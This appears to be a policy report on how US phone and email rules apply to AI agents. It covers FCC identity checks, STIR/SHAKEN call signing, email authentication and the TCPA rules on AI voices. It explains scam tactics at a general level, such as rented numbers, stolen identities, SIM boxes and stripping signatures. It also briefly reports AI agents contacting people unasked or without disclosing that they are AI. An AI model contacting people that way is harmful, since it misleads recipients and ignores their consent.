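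Whether the system complies with the current rule depends on whom a trial account can reach. Telnyx says that agents can use the trial to test voice and messaging, but doesn't say whether they can call any number they choose. If the account can reach only test lines or numbers whose holders have agreed, the company has little need to know the operator yet. If it can reach strangers, an originating provider is putting calls onto the public network for someone it doesn't know, which the 2020 rule forbids. The 2026 proposal would make this clearer by requiring a name, an address and a government-issued identification number before the customer gets access. An agent has no such number, so a person or organisation would have to provide theirs.

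Telnyx could make its claim true with a fairly small change. The company could let the agent sign up and experiment alone, but block calls and texts to the public until Telnyx has checked the owner's identity. It is also unclear from the announcement what counts as a "real" email address. If an address from another inbox company qualifies, the agent could supply that too, and identifying the owner would then depend entirely on how thorough the "full KYC" is.

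### Numbers that pass through several companies

Agents often get their numbers from resellers, so it matters whose customer the operator is. In April 2026 the Cloud Communications Alliance, a trade group, asked the FCC to let phone companies rely on identity checks that others had already done. The FCC declined "at this time". It thought such "KYC portability" could open a loophole and be as hard to comply with as the checks themselves.

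Suppose the dentist's software firm buys numbers from an issuing platform, which rents them from a carrier. If each company could rely on the previous one's customer check, the carrier might point to the platform and the platform to the software firm, which perhaps only took a card payment. The FCC does not allow this. Taken literally, though, its rule would be burdensome, because the dentist might have to send the same documents to three companies, including two the practice has never heard of.

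However, the refusal doesn't settle who counts as the carrier's customer. If it is the platform, the carrier can comply without knowing who the dentist is, but if it is the dentist, the carrier must check someone it has no contract with, with two other businesses in between. The FCC comes closest to addressing this when it asks whether to demand more information from customers that use "dialing platforms that may lack strong KYC requirements". That would help when there is a single platform, but hardly when there is a chain of them.

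Two other proposals could narrow the gap. In May 2026 the FCC proposed that each phone company should know its direct upstream provider, the one that hands it calls. The company would have to collect and verify that provider's business details, keep them for four years and monitor its traffic, according to TransNexus' *FCC Know-Your-Upstream-Provider and SHAKEN rules adopted*. The May proposal also defines "provider" broadly, and the FCC repeated that definition in July. It covers companies with no network of their own, including those that resell internet-based phone service connected to the public network.

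An issuing platform that sells agents numbers for ordinary calls might well fall under that definition. If the FCC applied the same definition to the identity rule, the platform would have to check the dentist, and the carrier would have to check only the platform. An emailed code like AgentPhone's would then no longer be enough to open an account.

Banking rules let a bank rely on another financial institution's identity check if the reliance is reasonable, a federal regulator supervises that institution, and the institution certifies every year under contract that it has an anti-money-laundering programme and will carry out the check. This allows some portability, with safeguards that the phone industry lacks. The FCC has reason to refuse portability while nobody supervises the platforms' checks. If it later audited or licensed the platforms, most of the reason for making every company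 repeat the checks would disappear.

The agency asks whether providers could use sources such as credit reports instead of collecting all the information themselves, and whether using an accredited verification firm should protect a provider from penalties. Relying on such a firm differs from trusting a reseller because the firm doesn't sell calls.

### Direct access to phone numbers

Resellers get their numbers from companies that obtain them in bulk. Providers of internet-based phone service (VoIP) once had to get numbers through a traditional carrier. Since a 2015 FCC order, authorised providers have been able to apply directly to the administrators who hand out US numbers. EconoTimes' *FCC Weighs New Security Checks for Direct U.S. Phone Number Access* (2026) explains that this "direct access" can lower providers' costs and make it simpler to move numbers between companies.

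The FCC has tightened its authorisation terms in stages. At first, it required certifications about robocalls, public safety and national security only from new applicants. In December 2025 it extended this requirement to existing holders, giving them 30 days from the effective date to file. On 19 November 2026 it adopted a stricter authorisation process and new certifications focused on national security for new and existing holders, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*.

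Most of the attention went to the order's effect on Chinese companies. *China slams US ban on its telecoms' access to American phone numbers* (2026) reports that the order bars China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American phone numbers, and that China's commerce ministry demanded that the United States withdraw the ban and threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access* (2026) reports that the FCC also planned to exclude internet-based providers that use equipment from companies on its national security list, such as Huawei and ZTE. Carr said the measure would strengthen the "first line of defense" against illegal robocallers.

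The order affects AI agents indirectly. It governs who may draw numbers from the national supply, which an issuing platform that rents from Twilio or Telnyx does not do. A scammer who wants numbers for an agent will still go to a reseller. The order could help if some of the companies it removes have been supplying numbers carelessly, but a company that loses direct access may still be able to get numbers through a carrier that has it. A separate FCC proceeding, opened in March 2026, is more relevant to operators because it partly concerns what companies with access to numbers know about their own customers.

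### Objections

Identity checks require phone companies to hold more of the information that thieves want. If a carrier keeps copies of passports and driving licences for four years after each customer leaves, a single break-in could expose many people. US officials said in late 2024 that the Chinese state-sponsored group Salt Typhoon had stolen call records from American phone companies. The FCC asks whether companies' current security is good enough to protect more personal data. Companies could keep the result of a check and delete the document, which would reduce the harm from a theft but leave investigators with less evidence when an identity turned out to be false.

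Some people have good reasons not to give a phone company their name, such as a woman hiding from a violent partner or an employee who wants to report a crime. Prepaid phones serve them, as well as many people who just want a cheap line. Much of this objection to identity checks concerns ordinary phone service. A business that has an agent call the public can hardly claim to need anonymity, and the FCC is considering requirements that grow stricter with call volume. Customers who are checked can still stay anonymous to the people they call, though the phone company would have a record that investigators could subpoena. That may be enough protection for someone hiding from a stalker, but it isn't enough for a source who fears the government, and a rule that covered every customer would need some exception for such people.

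Small phone companies object to the cost. About 96% of the competitive local carriers in the FCC's figures count as small businesses. The FCC tentatively concludes that the added cost will be minimal because many providers already make such checks. But it also justifies the proposal by saying that some providers do too little, and for those the cost can't be minimal. It doesn't estimate how much a check would cost. It estimates that consumers lose $850 million a year to scam calls, but not how much of that the new checks would prevent.

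WISPA, which represents small wireless internet providers, raised these burdens with the FCC before the vote. Two other industry groups, the Voice on the Net Coalition and INCOMPAS, suggested that the agency issue baseline guidance and protect companies that follow it from enforcement. With such a safe harbour, Telnyx would have known clearly what to check. But companies might also complete the required checks and ignore an obviously suspicious customer. Ending the protection once a company had seen warning signs would avoid much of that problem.

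Determined criminals will use other people's identities, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A stolen passport belongs to a real person with a real address, so it may pass every check that a forged one fails. The record will then lead investigators to a victim. A gang could also pay someone to open accounts in their own name. The FCC accepts that callers may submit fake or stolen information, and it mainly responds with verification, which works better against invented identities than stolen ones. Verifying customers again when their traffic changes is more promising, because a thief can copy a dentist's documents much more easily than a dentist's pattern of calls.

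Checks can be worth having even if criminals sometimes beat them. If every new number required a fresh stolen identity, scammers would pay more to replace each one, and Heiding and colleagues found that AI scam calls make little profit. This works only if companies compare applications and notice when the same identity, card or device reappears.

### What SIM registration has achieved

Roughly 150 countries have a broader version of this policy. They require people to register before using a prepaid SIM card, usually citing crime or terrorism. The GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, reported in 2016 that there was no empirical evidence that registration directly reduces crime. Operators have an interest in that conclusion because they pay for registration, but governments have produced little evidence against it.

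Mexico created a national register in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after an assessment found that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it targeted. The Philippines began compulsory registration at the end of 2022. In September 2023, investigators told a Senate hearing that they had registered a SIM card with a photograph of a monkey. The registration systems evidently did not always check the identity that the law required people to submit.

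This evidence does not come from a controlled test. Crime rates change for many reasons, and a SIM register might help solve individual cases without lowering the national total. Still, the experience with these registers is evidence against collecting details from everyone and verifying few of them. It provides less evidence about closely checking the much smaller number of customers who want to place thousands of calls, because no SIM register was designed to do that. The FCC's proposal includes both a universal requirement and extra checks on high-volume callers, and the record gives more reason to doubt the universal requirement.

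One argument for extending some checks to prepaid cards is that if the FCC tightened the rules only for business accounts, some callers would switch to prepaid cards bought in bulk. The FCC points out that fraudsters send text messages from SIM boxes, machines that hold many cards at once. Limiting bulk purchases would address this problem more directly than checking the identity of everyone who buys a single card.

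### Inboxes

No general US law requires a company to identify a customer before opening an email account. The FCC's rule covers companies that originate voice calls. The agency asks whether stronger checks would also reduce abuse in text messaging, but its proposal does not cover email. The federal law on commercial email applies mainly to senders and the businesses they promote, and it lets email providers decide whom to serve.

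The difference arises because US phone numbers come from a common supply that the FCC oversees, while anyone who controls a domain can create as many email addresses on it as they like and run the mail server too. The FCC cites its power over numbering as part of its authority for the identity rule. If Congress required AgentMail or Nylas to check identity documents, a dishonest operator could use a foreign host or set up its own server, so most of the burden would fall on honest customers.

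The remaining checks depend on each company's own policy. AgentMail relaxes its daily limit once a human verifies an inbox, but that person has not necessarily proved who they are. A customer who uses their own domain leaves a record with its registrar, and paying by card also leaves a record. These records are often enough to find an ordinary business, but a fraudster with a stolen card can avoid being traced.

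An inbox company could reasonably ask for more identification from a customer who wants a thousand inboxes than from one who wants a single address for delivery notices. A phone company should give an email address almost no weight as evidence of identity, since an agent can create the address and read the confirmation message itself.

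## Authenticating calls and emails

Even if an issuing platform has checked the dentist's papers thoroughly, a call showing the dentist's number may come from someone else. For decades callers could display any number they liked, and email senders could put any address in the "from" line. To detect this, US phone companies now use a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN, and mail hosts use three called SPF, DKIM and DMARC.

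### How a phone company signs a call

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, developed the STIR protocols. SHAKEN, written by the telephone industry body ATIS with the SIP Forum, standardises how phone companies apply them. The TRACED Act of 2019 made the system compulsory on internet-based phone networks. The signature travels in the message that sets up an internet-based call, so it can't cross older networks, which don't use that message.

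Suppose the practice's agent calls a patient about Thursday's appointment. The originating provider adds a small signed token, called a PASSporT, to the set-up message. It contains:

- the calling number ("orig")
- the called number ("dest")
- the time of signing ("iat")
- the attestation, which is A, B or C ("attest")
- an identifier that the signing company chooses for the source of the call ("origid").

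The token comes with a web address where other companies can find the signer's certificate. Any company along the path can read the token, but if anyone alters a digit, the signature no longer matches.

The certificate links the signature to a particular phone company. To get one, the company first needs an industry company number and a registration form on file with the FCC. It can then obtain a credential called a service provider code token from the firm iconectiv. It presents this token to one of 11 approved certification authorities, which issues the certificate, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). Certificates expire, so the company has to show again that it is entitled to one.

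An industry board, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the conditions for a company's credential and can revoke it. STI-GA (2026) reports that many companies joined and many left during 2025 because of FCC enforcement and other orders.

The dentist has no certificate of this kind, and neither does an issuing platform unless it qualifies as a phone company. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) allows a phone company to hire a contractor to sign calls, but the company must choose the attestation itself and have the contractor use the company's own certificate. Careless signing can therefore be traced to the company rather than its contractor.

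At the other end, the terminating provider fetches the certificate, checks that it is still valid and that an approved authority issued it, and uses its public key to verify the signature. It also compares the numbers in the token with those in the set-up message and checks that the signing time is recent, so nobody can reuse a token copied from an earlier call. If these checks pass, the provider knows which company signed the call and that nobody has changed the number since. It can use the attestation to help decide whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

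### What A, B and C mean

A phone company may give a call an A, or full attestation, if it meets three conditions:

1. It is responsible for putting the call onto the internet-based phone network.
2. It has a direct, authenticated relationship with its customer and can identify that customer.
3. It has established a verified association between the customer and the calling number.

A company that signs a call with an A is claiming that nobody has spoofed the number. It gives a B, or partial attestation, when it has identified its customer but can't confirm the customer's link to the number. It gives a C, or gateway attestation, when it has no relationship with the call's originator, such as when a call arrives from abroad. A call with a B or C may be genuine, but the signer can't confirm that.

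These definitions are loose in two ways. The ATIS standard lets each company decide what gives a customer a legitimate right to a number, and warns only that the company's reputation may depend on how strict it is. ATIS's technical reports also count a reseller as a "customer", so the customer may not be the person or business making the call.

### The booking agent's call

The same call from the practice can receive any of the three attestations, depending on who supplied the number and which company puts the call onto the network.

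| Arrangement | What the signing company knows | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| The practice rents a number from a carrier, which also originates the call | The practice and its right to the number | A |
| A platform rents the number from a carrier and sends the call through that carrier | The platform and its right to the number | A |
| A platform rents the number from one carrier and sends the call through another | The platform, but not its right to the number | B, unless the platform can prove that right |
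| The agent displays the practice's main number, which a local phone company issued, and calls through another carrier | The carrier's own customer, but not that customer's right to the number | B, unless the customer can prove that right |
| The call leaves through a foreign phone company and enters the US through a gateway | Neither the practice nor its right to the number | C |

In the second arrangement, the carrier may never have heard of the practice. The FCC says a carrier serving a reseller is supposed to base the attestation on what it knows about the reseller, so the A means the carrier knows the platform. But companies apply the criteria inconsistently. Some carriers may give a reseller's calls a C because they wrongly think they are only passing the calls along.

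The fourth arrangement is lawful, and a practice might reasonably prefer it because patients recognise the main number. But a call made this way may get a B, while an impostor who rents their own number and calls the same patients gets an A.

Telnyx's trial accounts for agents would be hard to classify because the agents' owners may be unknown. If such an agent could call the public, Telnyx would not have identified the customer, which both A and B require. That leaves C, but the Governance Authority's guidance treats a C from the originating provider as improper. Telnyx owns the trial accounts, so it could perhaps name itself as the customer and give an A, which would be accurate about the number but would not identify the agent's operator.

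### What an A is worth

TransNexus, which sells call-signing and robocall-prevention software, publishes monthly figures on signed calls. The figures cover calls that hundreds of phone companies using its products receive from others, so they are not a sample of all US calls. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026) drew on calls from 1,557 signing companies.

In August 2026, 1.6% of calls with an A were robocalls, compared with 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). A call with an A was about a fifth as likely to be a robocall as one with a C, so the attestation is informative. But far more calls had an A (33.8% of all calls received) than a B (5.7%) or a C (8.0%). Multiplying these shares by the robocall rates suggests that about four in ten signed robocalls had an A, and a phone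 company that trusted every A would let them all through.

TransNexus counts robocalls, some of which are lawful. Numeracle, a caller identity company, told the FCC in October 2025 that 48% of illegal calls had A-level attestation.

The FCC must report to Congress every three years on the system's effectiveness. In its latest report, from 2025, the agency said signatures are useful for tracing calls and for software that blocks or labels them. It also acknowledged that wrong attestations are a problem and can lead that software to block or label the wrong calls. These findings don't show how many illegal calls the signatures have prevented. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025) notes that the agency was still asking what standard to use to assess effectiveness when it requested comments for the report. Eight commenters said that older network segments undermined the system,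 and five complained of improper A attestations, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*.

### Honest signatures on illegal calls

A scammer doesn't need to spoof a number if renting one costs a few dollars. The impostor who is after patients' card details could open an account with a stolen identity and rent a local number. The carrier issued the number and believes it knows the customer, so it would give the call an A-level attestation. The number in the token would belong to that account. STIR/SHAKEN is designed to expose false numbers, so it wouldn't catch a caller who uses a real number and lies during the conversation.

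SIM boxes, machines that hold many mobile SIM cards, work in much the same way. Transaction Network Services (TNS, 2026) explains that they let scammers start calls inside a mobile carrier's trusted network, where the calls receive A-level attestation.

An accurate signature still has some value in these cases. The certificate identifies a phone company with a customer record for the number, and the scammer can't shift the blame to an innocent subscriber.

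### Signers who attest too generously

Other calls receive an A they should not have. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave A attestations to the fake Biden robocalls. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers and found that more than half had an A or B.

TNS found that certain top carriers gave an A-level attestation to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025, and smaller carriers gave one to 57% of theirs. This is unusually clear evidence that the attestations were wrong, whether or not the calls were scams, because a company can't have verified a customer's right to an invalid number.

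Some of these mistakes are probably deliberate. ZipDX, a conferencing company active in robocall policy, gave the FCC evidence that companies may give calls too high an attestation to make them look trustworthy, or too low an attestation to attract less scrutiny. In September 2025, the most prolific signers of robocalls gave an A to 89.4% of the calls they signed, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). In August 2026, the ten worst signers gave an A to 71% of their calls. They gave a C to another 27%, and 69% of those were robocalls.

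In its May 2026 notice, the FCC attributes improper attestations primarily to a lack of specific rules, then in the next paragraph mainly to companies acting in bad faith. The difference matters because clearer definitions help only companies that want to comply. Both causes appear to contribute. Top carriers have little to gain from signing invalid numbers, so their 8% looks more like error, but a company whose signed calls are mostly robocalls is unlikely to be just confused about the standard.

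### Signatures that get lost

If a call loses its signature on an older network and then returns to an internet-based one, the next company may sign it again, but only with a C-level attestation, because that company didn't originate the call.

TNS, which analyses traffic for more than 500 operators, found that 85% of calls between the largest US carriers were signed in 2025, little changed from 86% in 2024 (TNS, 2025). Of the calls signed in 2025, 93% had an A-level attestation. TNS counts Verizon, UScellular, T-Mobile, Lumen, Comcast, Charter and AT&T as the largest carriers. Only 17.5% of calls between smaller carriers were signed. TNS sells call analytics, branded calling and a service that helps smaller carriers leave older networks.

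An agent's call may fall into neither group, because it often starts with a company such as Twilio and ends with one such as Verizon. The closest figure is from TNS's *SIM Boxing and Other Evolving Tactics Exploit Non-IP Traffic* (2025), which reports that 21% of calls originating outside the largest carriers were signed in the first half of 2025. That average includes companies that still run old switches, so calls from an internet-based carrier are probably signed more often.

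In its May 2026 notice, the FCC worried that the problem might be getting worse. In TransNexus' data, the share of calls still signed on arrival had fallen from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025. By August 2026 it had risen to 54.8%, the highest TransNexus has recorded. (Its figures for A, B and C add up to only 47.5%, and it doesn't explain the difference.) Even then, almost half of calls arrived unsigned, so a terminating provider can't treat a missing signature as evidence of fraud.

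Some of the loss may be intentional. Groups including the trade association ACA International told the FCC that scammers route calls over older connections to remove the signature. A phone company that did this could claim to sign all its calls and still avoid being identified by its signature. ZipDX found that the originating provider had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks, which are investigations that follow a suspect call back to its source.

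### What the FCC proposed in May 2026

The FCC proposed to write the A, B and C criteria into its own rules and define what counts as proof. A phone company could confirm a customer's right to a number if it assigned the number itself or if a reseller gave it a special certificate that traces back to the company that did. A customer's general promise to use only its own numbers would no longer be enough. Phone companies would also have to satisfy the FCC's identity rules before giving an A or a B, and could not sell better attestations or lower them to punish a customer.

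These changes would make a wrong A easier to punish, but they wouldn't stop a scammer from getting an accurate A for a rented number. The FCC also asks whether stricter criteria would justify forbidding phone companies to block A calls or label them as spam. That is worrying because, under such a ban, anyone who could pass an identity check with stolen papers could call the public without being blocked or labeled.

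The proposal on resale matters most for agents. The company that directly serves the end user would choose the attestation, even if it has no network of its own, and the carrier would have to sign the call accordingly. For the dentist, that company would probably be the issuing platform. This makes sense because the platform deals with the practice and can keep a record of its calls. But the FCC sees a risk that the carrier might have to sign a call with an A attestation without knowing whether it was justified. A platform that checks customers with an emailed code would be choosing the attestation that the patient's phone company receives.

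The FCC also asks whether such companies should obtain their own credentials and have calls signed with their own certificates. This seems the better version because the platform would go through the same vetting as a carrier, and its name would be on every call, so an investigator could contact it directly. The trade group INCOMPAS objected in 2023 that many resellers can't get the company number they would need, though the FCC says it knows of no such barrier.

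Neither version works unless the platform counts as a voice service provider. In 2023 Numeracle gave the FCC an example much like the dentist's, a software company that lets medical offices schedule automated reminder calls. Such a company probably doesn't think of itself as a phone company, and Numeracle said it was unclear whether the signing rules applied to it. The FCC's new definitions are meant to settle such cases, but the agency is still asking how to treat cloud calling services. If the software company counts as the end user instead of a provider, the attestation will again describe the software company, with no mention of the dentist.

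Several other proposals deal with missing signatures:

- Phone companies could not deliberately route a call over an older network when they were able to keep the signature intact.
- Intermediate and terminating providers would have to block unsigned internet-based calls that displayed US numbers, except emergency and other public safety calls. Gateways receiving calls from abroad would be exempt.
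- Every intermediate provider that received an unsigned call from an older network would have to sign it before passing it on as an internet-based call.
- Companies could no longer claim an exemption on the ground that they were unable to obtain credentials. The FCC reviewed 338 such claims and found none of the reasons given by ordinary phone companies convincing.

The agency recognises that dishonest companies might respond by giving up internet-based connections. Success could also be hard to measure. If every intermediate provider added a C to calls from older networks, the share of signed calls would rise sharply, but nobody would know much more about the callers. The share of calls with an accurate A would be a better measure.

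The FCC appears not to have adopted these proposals by early December 2026.

### How mail hosts check a domain

Email authentication is based on domains. Anyone who controls a domain can take part by publishing the necessary entries in the domain name system, without approval from a board.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail. The patient's mail host checks whether the server delivering a message is on that list. However, SPF checks the domain in the return address that servers use for bounced messages, not the "from" address, which is the only one the patient normally sees. SPF also tends to fail when someone forwards a message, because the forwarding server isn't on the original domain's list.

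With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the body of an email and some of its headers with a private key, and the receiving host verifies the signature with the matching public key, which it finds under the signing domain. The signature can survive forwarding if nobody alters the signed parts. But the signing domain doesn't have to match the domain in the "from" line, so a bulk mail company can sign a customer's email with the company's own domain.

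DMARC ties these checks to the address the patient sees. A message passes DMARC if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the "from" line. The domain's owner also publishes a request that hosts deliver failed messages as usual, treat them as suspicious or reject them. Hosts don't have to follow this request. They can send the owner reports on the messages they receive, which may reveal that someone is forging the domain.

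If the practice's agent writes from the practice's own domain, a DMARC pass is good evidence that whoever controls the domain authorised the message, but it doesn't show that this person is a dentist. An impostor can register a domain that looks like the practice's, publish the right entries and pass all three checks. This helps explain how fraudulent emails like those sent with the ATHR phone scam kit can get through.

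### Thousands of agents on one domain

Suppose the practice uses a default address such as sales-agent-a1b2c3@inkboxmail.com, and thousands of other operators do the same. If Inkbox has set up its domain properly, all their messages come from approved servers and have a valid signature that matches the "from" line. The authentication checks then give the same results for the booking agent and a scammer's agent.

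The checks prove that the message came through Inkbox's domain. They don't verify the part of the address before the @ sign, so the recipient has to trust Inkbox to stop one agent from writing as another. They also don't verify the display name, so a scammer could put the practice's name in front of an address on the shared domain and the message would still pass. A DMARC pass on a shared domain, like an A attestation for a call from a platform's number, can leave the operator unidentified.

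Operators on a shared domain also share its reputation. Mail hosts use a domain's sending history to decide what to do with new messages, so one operator's spam can send another's appointment reminders to the junk folder. A host could block only the offending address, but the operator can quickly create another. The platform can identify which customer sent the spam and close that account, so its monitoring matters more than any check by the recipient's host.

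A separate domain for each operator, the usual arrangement at Nylas, largely solves this problem because mail hosts can judge each domain on its own record. A subdomain for each operator would be a cheaper compromise, especially if the platform put a verified business name in it. However, an agent that signs itself up in seconds is unlikely to have its own domain, so the least identifiable agents will probably remain on shared domains.

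### What the signatures leave out

None of these signatures shows whether the caller or sender is an AI. A PASSporT has the same fields whether a person or a language model is talking, and a mail server signs text from either in the same way.

Authentication doesn't reliably identify the agent either. If the practice has one agent for bookings and another for unpaid bills, and both use the same number, their calls may also have the same attestation. Authentication may not identify the operator either, as the reseller and shared-domain examples show. The FCC conceded in October 2025 that, for consumers generally, call authentication "often does not let them know who is calling".

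Phone companies could fill part of this gap with the "origid" field, which they already use. It can identify a whole network, a single customer or a group of customers, and ATIS recommends keeping it the same over time. A carrier could give each operator on a platform its own permanent identifier. The patient's phone company could then tell that calls from many changing numbers came from one operator without learning who it was, and an investigator could ask the carrier for the operator's name.

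The FCC is considering a different use for the field, which would hold a standard code for the phone company. That would help investigators find the company, but if the code replaced the customer identifier, operators would be harder to tell apart. For agents, it would be better to include both. DKIM has an optional tag for the individual user behind a message. A mail platform could use it in a similar way, though receiving hosts don't have to give it any meaning.

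### Rich call data and delegate certificates

Rich call data extends the PASSporT so that it can carry a business name, a logo and a reason for the call. The agent's call could include the practice's name, covered by a signature, and the patient's phone could display it. How useful this is depends on who checked the name. A platform could also use the reason for the call to say that the caller is an automated assistant, but the reason is free text, so the patient's phone company can't use it as reliably as a standard field.

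A delegate certificate, authorised by the company that assigned a number, helps prove the holder's right to use it. The certificate covers only that holder's numbers. In the booking example, a platform that rents its number from one carrier and calls through another could show the second carrier this certificate and get an A instead of a B. The practice could do the same for its main number if the FCC lets ordinary businesses take part as well as phone companies.

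A delegate certificate also identifies the company that assigned the number, so that company would find it harder to deny any connection with the calls. In 2024 the FCC declined to require carriers to accept these certificates, and it is now asking again whether it should. A requirement would help honest operators, whose certificates are useless if the originating carrier ignores them.

### VESPER

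Wendt and Sliwa (2025), in *VESPER*, combine delegate certificates with checked information about the number's holder and a public record. The process would work as follows for the dentist:

1. The company that assigns the number records the practice as its holder under an opaque identifier and can issue a token proving the practice's right to use it.
2. A "claim agent", a vetting organisation, checks other details such as the business name and issues a token for those.
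3. The practice presents both tokens to a certification authority, which issues a delegate certificate limited to that number and those details.
4. A "notary agent" records the certificate in a transparency log.
5. The practice, or presumably a platform acting for it, signs each call with the certificate.

The patient's phone company would check the signature, the certificate, the number, the permitted details and the log entry. Companies could watch the log for conflicting claims, such as a second business using the dentist's name. The log can store a cryptographic fingerprint instead of private details, so someone could prove a right to a number without publishing their name.

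Of the standards discussed here, VESPER comes closest to naming an agent's operator in a form that others can check. But Wendt and Sliwa's July 2025 draft leaves the hardest work, vetting businesses and resolving disputes, for others to define, and it has only a placeholder for its security analysis. The draft expired in January 2026, and in May the FCC still described the standard as in development.

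The draft has no field for AI, but its certificates could support one, because the certificate format lets an issuer require certain fields in every token the holder signs. If the standards bodies defined an "AI agent" field, a platform that serves only agents could arrange for certificates that require it, and a customer's calls would fail verification without it. The customer could still buy a number from an ordinary phone company and not disclose the use of AI, so a missing field would not prove that the caller was human.

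### Checking who answers

STIR originally authenticated only the caller. *Connected Identity for Secure Telephone Identity Revisited (STIR)* (Peterson and Wendt, 2026), published as the standard RFC 9970 in June 2026, adds authentication for the answering side. When a call goes through, the answering side can return a signed token for the number the caller has reached, if its equipment supports the system and it has a suitable certificate.

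The main purpose is to detect hijacked calls. Attackers can sometimes redirect calls meant for a bank, hospital or emergency service to their own line. If an attacker diverted the practice's number, a patient's phone company could notice that the expected signature was missing or came from someone else. An agent calling a bank for its user would benefit from the same check before giving account details. Until the new system is widespread, though, a missing signature will often mean only that the other side hasn't adopted it.

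RFC 9970 can also help websites that send login codes by phone confirm that the call reached the right number. It can't show that a person is there, so an agent that rents a number to collect codes would pass the check.

Peterson and Wendt also point out that someone can transfer a call after it has been answered, sometimes in a way the caller's side can't detect. The standard covers the messages that set up and control a call, but doesn't check who is speaking. It also doesn't help when the victim dials a number supplied by a fraudster. Someone who calls the number in an ATHR email could receive a valid signature confirming that they had reached that number, with the fraudster's agent on the other end.

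## Telling people that an AI is calling and for whom

A call from the practice's booking agent can pass every technical check and still leave the patient unsure whether a machine is talking and which business it is calling for. During the call, the agent must therefore disclose that it is an AI and name its operator, which are two separate duties. The operator may also have a third duty, to get the patient's consent before the agent makes contact.

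Disclosing that an AI is making contact is different from having the recipient's consent. The thank-you email to Rob Pike identified its sender as an AI system and named the project behind it, but Pike was furious because he had never asked to hear from it. In Inkbox's sample voicemail from "Ava", the patient may well have agreed to the call, but the message doesn't disclose that Ava is an AI or mention the business.

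US federal law imposes these duties unevenly:

| Duty | Call with an AI voice | Text | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get consent | Required beforehand for mobile and home numbers, with exceptions; in writing for sales calls under FCC rules | Required if an autodialer sends the text; sales texts must also respect the do-not-call registry | Not required, but recipients can opt out of commercial email |
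| Disclose the AI | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty |
| Name the operator | Business name at the start, phone number during or after the message | Seller's name in sales texts | Accurate sender details, plus a postal address in commercial email |

### AI voices and consent

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 forbids using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" in calls to mobile phones unless the person called has agreed, the call is for an emergency or the FCC has made an exemption. After the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the FCC voted unanimously in February 2024 to confirm that this rule covers AI-generated voices, as The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) recounts.

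The ruling changes little for the dentist's call about Thursday's appointment, because the FCC has long held that people who give a business their number agree to calls related to the reason they gave it. The whitening offer is advertising, so the FCC's rules require the practice to get each patient's written consent before the agent calls. The strangers whose details the agent looked up have not consented to any calls.

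Courts don't have to accept the FCC's ruling on AI voices. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that district courts hearing TCPA lawsuits must interpret the law themselves, giving the agency's view only "appropriate respect". Judges have since departed from the FCC on other points. Some have held that a text message is not a "telephone call" under the do-not-call rules, and in 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that spoken consent is enough for prerecorded sales calls. The ruling on AI voices looks safer than the FCC's positions on those points, since a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, but operators can no longer treat it as settled everywhere.

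### One conversational call for one person

The TCPA covers "any call" with an artificial voice and sets no minimum number of calls, so it can apply when an AI agent phones one plumber about a leaking tap, even though Congress had in mind machines that played the same recording to thousands of people. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order prepared for the agency's meeting on 30 September, also counts any call made with an artificial voice message as a robocall.

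An agent's call is unlikely to fall outside the law just because the agent can hold a conversation. An operator could argue that a conversation is not a "message", and the provision on home lines gives this argument some support, because it forbids using an artificial voice "to deliver a message". But the provision on mobile phones doesn't contain those words. In 2020 the FCC's consumer bureau also rejected a similar argument about soundboards, which let a human caller reply by playing recorded clips.

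Errand calls are easier to defend. A plumber who advertises a mobile number for bookings has arguably invited booking calls, and the consent rules don't cover most business landlines. An assistant such as Meta's Muse therefore usually runs little legal risk when it calls a restaurant. The risk would be higher if it called the mobile phone of a neighbour who had never given the user the number.

Texts are regulated much more lightly than calls. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), equipment counts as an autodialer only if it uses a random or sequential number generator, and an agent working through a patient list doesn't need one. So a single call by an AI agent may require consent that a thousand texted appointment reminders do not. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) describes a petition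 from Joe Shields, who wants the agency to treat a system as an autodialer if a "perfunctory human being" merely clicks a button to send thousands of texts an hour. An AI agent could send those texts without a person clicking at all.

The FCC may also make it harder for people to withdraw consent to calls from agents. Since 2015 people have been able to revoke consent in any reasonable way, which would include telling the agent to stop. The FCC's September draft would instead let callers name one exclusive method, and would apply a request to stop one category of informational call to that category alone. Banks and other businesses had complained that they had to process unusual requests by hand. That complaint is fair for recordings and reply texts, but weak when a business's agent can understand "please stop calling" and record the request at once. If the FCC lets callers choose an exclusive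 method, it should still make them honour a request spoken to an agent.

### The disclosure rules proposed in 2024

In August 2024 the FCC proposed that callers using an AI-generated voice say so clearly at the beginning of each call. Consent forms would also have to warn people that they might be agreeing to AI-generated calls, or to AI-generated content in autodialed texts. The agency's existing rules require artificial-voice callers to identify themselves, but not to explain what technology they use.

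The FCC's proposal (Federal Register, 2024) defines an AI-generated call as one that uses AI to produce voice or text "to communicate with a called party over an outbound telephone call". The FCC left out incoming calls because the TCPA covers only calls that someone makes or initiates. A patient who returned Ava's voicemail, or a victim who dialled the number in an ATHR phishing email, would therefore have no right to be told that they were talking to an AI. Excluding incoming calls made sense for phone menus, which nobody mistakes for a person, but it makes less sense for an agent that uses the same voice whether it dials or answers.

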